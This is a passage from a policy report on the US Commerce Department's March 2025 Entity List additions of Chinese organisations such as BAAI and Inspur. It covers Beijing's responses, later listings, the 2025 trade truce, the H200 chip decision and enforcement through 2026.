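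The Wire China reported that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on the risks of AI. Singer and colleagues were more cautious, writing that it "could erect further barriers" between the United States and CnAISDA's members. (Elmgren and Guest also wrote the IAPS study, so the two are not independent assessments of BAAI.)

The export rules make this concern plausible. An American can give a public talk at BAAI's conference without a license, but much practical safety work is not public. Singapore, for example, has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. Testers often keep their most effective methods private to prevent misuse. Unpublished methods fall outside the exemption for published information, so a US partner might need a license to share them with BAAI. BIS made no exception for safety research in BAAI's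 entry.

However, the listing is only one of several obstacles. Singer and colleagues also point to US officials' fear that technical cooperation would improve China's military capabilities, proposed laws that would restrict joint AI research, and the Trump administration's preference for promoting AI over discussing its dangers. A fall in American contact with BAAI after March 2025 would not by itself show that the listing caused it.

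A more basic objection is that an institution that does safety work can also do military work. Singer and colleagues describe Tsinghua University as the centre of CnAISDA, but McFaul and colleagues found seven military contracts there, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. BAAI's part in safety dialogues is a reason to consider the downsides of listing it, but it is not evidence that BIS was wrong about its defence work.

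International discussions on AI safety have continued since the listing. Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, two of the best-known scientists in the field, attended an IDAIS meeting in Shanghai in July 2025. It is unclear whether BAAI took part. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues more broadly that joint research on AI governance has continued and even intensified despite the political freeze between the two countries, although their governments are not coordinating policy.

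Official cooperation may be more sensitive to new listings. In a commentary on resuming AI talks between the two governments, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) argued that the main obstacles were political rather than technical. It said progress would require both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions before the talks.

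## How did Beijing, the companies and US observers react, and did Washington stay on course?

Beijing condemned the March 2025 additions but announced no countermeasure tied to them. Washington listed more Chinese organisations that September and October, then made no additions for at least eight months while it observed a trade truce with China. It also began allowing licensed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a much more powerful AI chip than the H20.

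### What the two ministries said

On 26 March 2025, Reuters asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China would take countermeasures. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on March 26, 2025*, Guo called the US action an abuse of the Entity List, "typical hegemonism" and a serious violation of international law. He said China would take "necessary steps" to protect its companies but did not specify them. He also called the US accusations false, without discussing any listed organisation or what BIS had alleged about it.

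China's commerce ministry said the additions would seriously harm the listed organisations and make global supply chains less stable and secure, according to CGTN's *China opposes U.S. addition of Chinese entities to export control list* (2025). It also accused the United States of depriving other countries of their right to develop. *US blacklisting of more Chinese firms threatens global supply chains* (Zhong, 2025) gives no figures to support the supply-chain claim.

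Vice-Premier He Lifeng spoke to US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer by video the same day, at the US's request. According to Zhong, He Lifeng complained about tariffs and a US trade investigation. Zhong's account of the call does not mention the Entity List, which suggests the listings were not Beijing's most urgent grievance that week.

### Did China retaliate?

China took two measures against US companies on 4 April 2025, ten days after the BIS announcement:

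- It put 16 US entities on its export control list, which barred Chinese exporters from sending them dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses).
- It put 11 US entities on its "unreliable entity list", which barred them from trade with China and from new investment there.

The timing suggests that the two measures were a response to the tariff dispute. China announced them on the same day as its retaliatory tariffs, after President Trump had announced his "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April. China later suspended both measures as part of the trade talks, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) describes the latest extension as a result of those talks.

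The official reason for the first measure is less helpful. The ministry cited national security and non-proliferation in *The Spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce responded to a reporter's question* (2025), and used almost the same words in June 2026, when it put ten more US entities on the export control list. That time, however, Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reported that a spokesperson had said separately that China was responding to a US decision to name more Chinese companies as military-linked. The ten included two rare earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth.

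The US decision concerned the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military, which is separate from the Entity List. The updated list had 188 entities, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, according to *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List* (Jamison, 2026).

Beijing can therefore link a countermeasure to a particular US blacklist, but it did not publicly do so for the March 2025 additions. The additions may still have been among its reasons for acting in April.

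### What the companies said

Most of the listed companies said little in public. *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units* (Freifeld, 2025), a Reuters report from the day of the announcement, says that the companies could not immediately be reached, not that they declined to comment. BAAI was an exception and protested publicly the next day.

CETC Chip, the publicly traded parent of Chongqing Southwest Integrated Circuit Design, said in a stock exchange announcement on 26 March that the Entity List addition would not have a "substantial impact" on the subsidiary and that its business was running normally, according to Yicai Global's *Outburst! The chip concept stock subsidiary was included in the Entity List* (2025). The parent company described Southwest as a designer of radio-frequency and analogue chips, mainly for mobile networks and satellite internet.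 BIS had added Southwest to the list over quantum technology, but the announcement as reported does not address that allegation.

CETC Chip's forecast is hard to reconcile with the commerce ministry's warning of serious harm. The company wanted to reassure investors, while the ministry wanted to show that the US action was damaging. CETC Chip also made its forecast one day after the listing, before Southwest could have known how its suppliers would react.

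### How observers read the March action

The Wall Street Journal described the additions as the clearest sign that Trump would set tighter limits on China's access to US technology than President Biden had. Caixin's *U.S. Adds Dozens More Chinese Firms to Trade Blacklist* (2025) instead presented them as a continuation of an existing effort to curb technology exports.

Some US specialists want BIS to list more companies, and more often. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has compared the Entity List to whack-a-mole, in which the player must keep hitting moles as they pop up. In *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, his colleagues Koren and Spicher (2026) give the example of Tenco Technology Company. BIS listed it in 2019 for trying to obtain US electronics for Iranian weapons, then had to revise the entry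 in 2022 and again in 2024 because the company had changed its name.

The same example shows the weakness of listing companies one at a time. A company can change its name or use a new intermediary much faster than a committee of several departments can respond. Koren and Spicher estimate that the Affiliates Rule brought about 20,000 companies in China under control, compared with the 53 that BIS named in March 2025.

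Bao Jianyun, an economist at Renmin University of China, raised a different objection, telling Global Times that US pressure would not hold back Chinese technology in the long run and could make Chinese companies more self-reliant. Global Times is a state newspaper, and Bao's prediction was one Beijing wanted to hear. But Chinese chipmakers' large share of China's AI server market in 2025 fits his view, though US limits on Nvidia's sales to all of China probably contributed more to that share than the Entity List did.

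### More additions in autumn 2025

At first, BIS kept adding Chinese organisations, but more slowly. From 2018 to 2024 it made additions every 35 days on average, according to Koren and Spicher. After March 2025 it waited more than five months before adding more.

The September round was broad. In *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), BIS listed 23 organisations under China, including:

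- seven companies in the Fudan Microelectronics and Sino IC group, which BIS accused of supplying China's military, government and security apparatus. Two of them received a footnote 4 designation, as Inspur's subsidiaries had in March, for their part in producing high-performance chips
- two companies that BIS said had bought US chipmaking equipment for listed parts of SMIC
- three biotechnology companies that BIS considered likely to use US goods for, or divert them to, a Chinese military medical academy
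- two research institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one over quantum and military space work and the other over links to China's high-altitude balloon programme.

BIS added another 29 entries on 8 October, 19 of them under China, and then made no more additions for at least eight months.

### How large a share was March 2025?

The March action accounted for more than half of the Chinese entries that BIS added between January 2025, when Trump returned to office, and June 2026. The table counts entries, not organisations.

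| Additions | All entries | Entries under China |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 82 | 53 |
| September 2025 | 32 | 23 |
| October 2025 | 29 | 19 |
| January to June 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 143 | 95 |

March accounts for 56 percent of the entries under China and 57 percent of all entries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 82 More Entities* gives the same March figures by country. The totals for all countries also match those in Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), which calls the entries "entities".

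Counting organisations instead of entries gives lower totals. The 32 September entries cover 29 organisations, because BIS listed one Fudan company under China, Singapore and Taiwan, and a shipping facilitator under both Iran and the United Arab Emirates. Of the 29 entries added in October, three are addresses rather than named organisations, according to BIS.

The table leaves out the Biden administration's listings in January 2025, which included the Chinese AI company Zhipu. Including them would lower March's share of the 2025 total.

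It also leaves out the second half of 2026, when BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies. Even if BIS had listed all seven under China, the March 2025 additions would still make up just over half of the larger total.

### The November 2025 truce

The pause in additions followed Trump's October 2025 meeting with President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea. After the meeting, the Commerce Department paused export control actions affecting China and suspended the Affiliates Rule, according to Koren and Spicher. China agreed to issue general licenses for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to US users and their suppliers, the National Law Review reported.

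Koren and Spicher say that China had retaliated against the Affiliates Rule. China answered the March listing of 53 organisations mainly with statements, but it was willing to use its control of important minerals once the restrictions reached thousands of companies. This contrast suggests that the breadth of a US measure mattered more to Beijing than the listing itself.

### The companies BIS held back

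In June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that the government had held back Entity List additions for the AI company DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The interagency committee had approved DeepSeek, CXMT and others for listing in 2025, but the Commerce Department had not published the additions, which have no effect on exporters until they are published.

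One of Reuters' sources said at least 75 of the Chinese entities due to be listed worked in advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. That is more than BIS listed under China in March 2025 in all fields combined. The sources also said Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who oversees export controls, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese parties for fear of raising tensions.

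The report relies on unnamed sources. BIS did not directly explain to Reuters why it had stopped publishing additions, saying only that it used many tools, including the Entity List, every day. Miller & Chevalier cite other reasons for a quiet period at BIS, including staff turnover and a long government shutdown. Those could explain why the committee reviewed fewer cases, but they explain less well why BIS would leave approved additions unpublished for months.

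A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations, an accusation at least as serious as the one against BAAI. Yet BIS did not list DeepSeek during the truce, though it had listed BAAI before it. If Reuters is right, a listing could depend as much on timing as on the strength of the allegation.

Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian repeated Beijing's accusation that the United States was abusing the Entity List. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) quoted an expert as saying that the reported delay, if true, would help to stabilise relations.

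### The H200 decision

Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chip was a clearer change of direction. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for sales to China, arguing that the United States benefits when Chinese companies use American technology. In January 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for some advanced chips with case-by-case review for exporters that meet security, testing and production criteria.

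Nvidia waited through several months of uncertainty from Beijing before it could confirm an order and restart production, according to Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to consider pausing active licenses for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and for intermediaries in Southeast Asia. They made the request after US prosecutors charged three Super Micro employees with smuggling $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to China.

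The H200 decision left the March listings in place and may have made them more damaging to Inspur. An unlisted Chinese company can now hope for approval, but Inspur Electronic still faces a policy of denial, which takes priority over the more lenient policy for the chip. The same policy would apply if Inspur acted as an intermediary, so a cloud company with permission to buy H200s would probably need another manufacturer to build them into servers.

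### Removals and enforcement

BIS removed none of the March additions through the end of June 2026. It removed only one entity from the list in that period, Arrow China Electronics Trade, in November 2025. Arnold & Porter, which represented Arrow, reported the removal in *U.S. Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025). BIS also deleted six aliases from another Chinese entry. After reviewing additional information, the committee decided that Arrow and the six aliases did not pose a significant risk.

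Arrow's case shows that a company can get off the list during a truce, but it is a poor guide to Inspur's chances. Arrow China belongs to a US electronics distributor, while BIS accused Inspur's subsidiaries of helping to build supercomputers for China's military.

BIS also continued to punish violations involving companies already on the list. Koren and Spicher found that six of its seven export enforcement actions in 2026, up to late June, arose from Entity List violations. Applied Materials, a chipmaking equipment maker, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments. Bosch received a penalty of about $36 million over German-made sensors and software for Huawei. The Bosch case depended on a rule for foreign-made goods similar to footnote 4, so sellers outside the United States have reason to take the March designations seriously.

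### November 2026: an extended truce and a new chip rule

Both governments extended the truce on 9 November 2026. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for another two months, and China did the same for its measures against the 16 US entities. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports the same extension for the 11 entities on China's other list.

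BIS issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips a week later, on 16 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Washington therefore tightened control over Chinese companies' use of chips abroad while its broadest restrictions on the affiliates of listed companies remained suspended.
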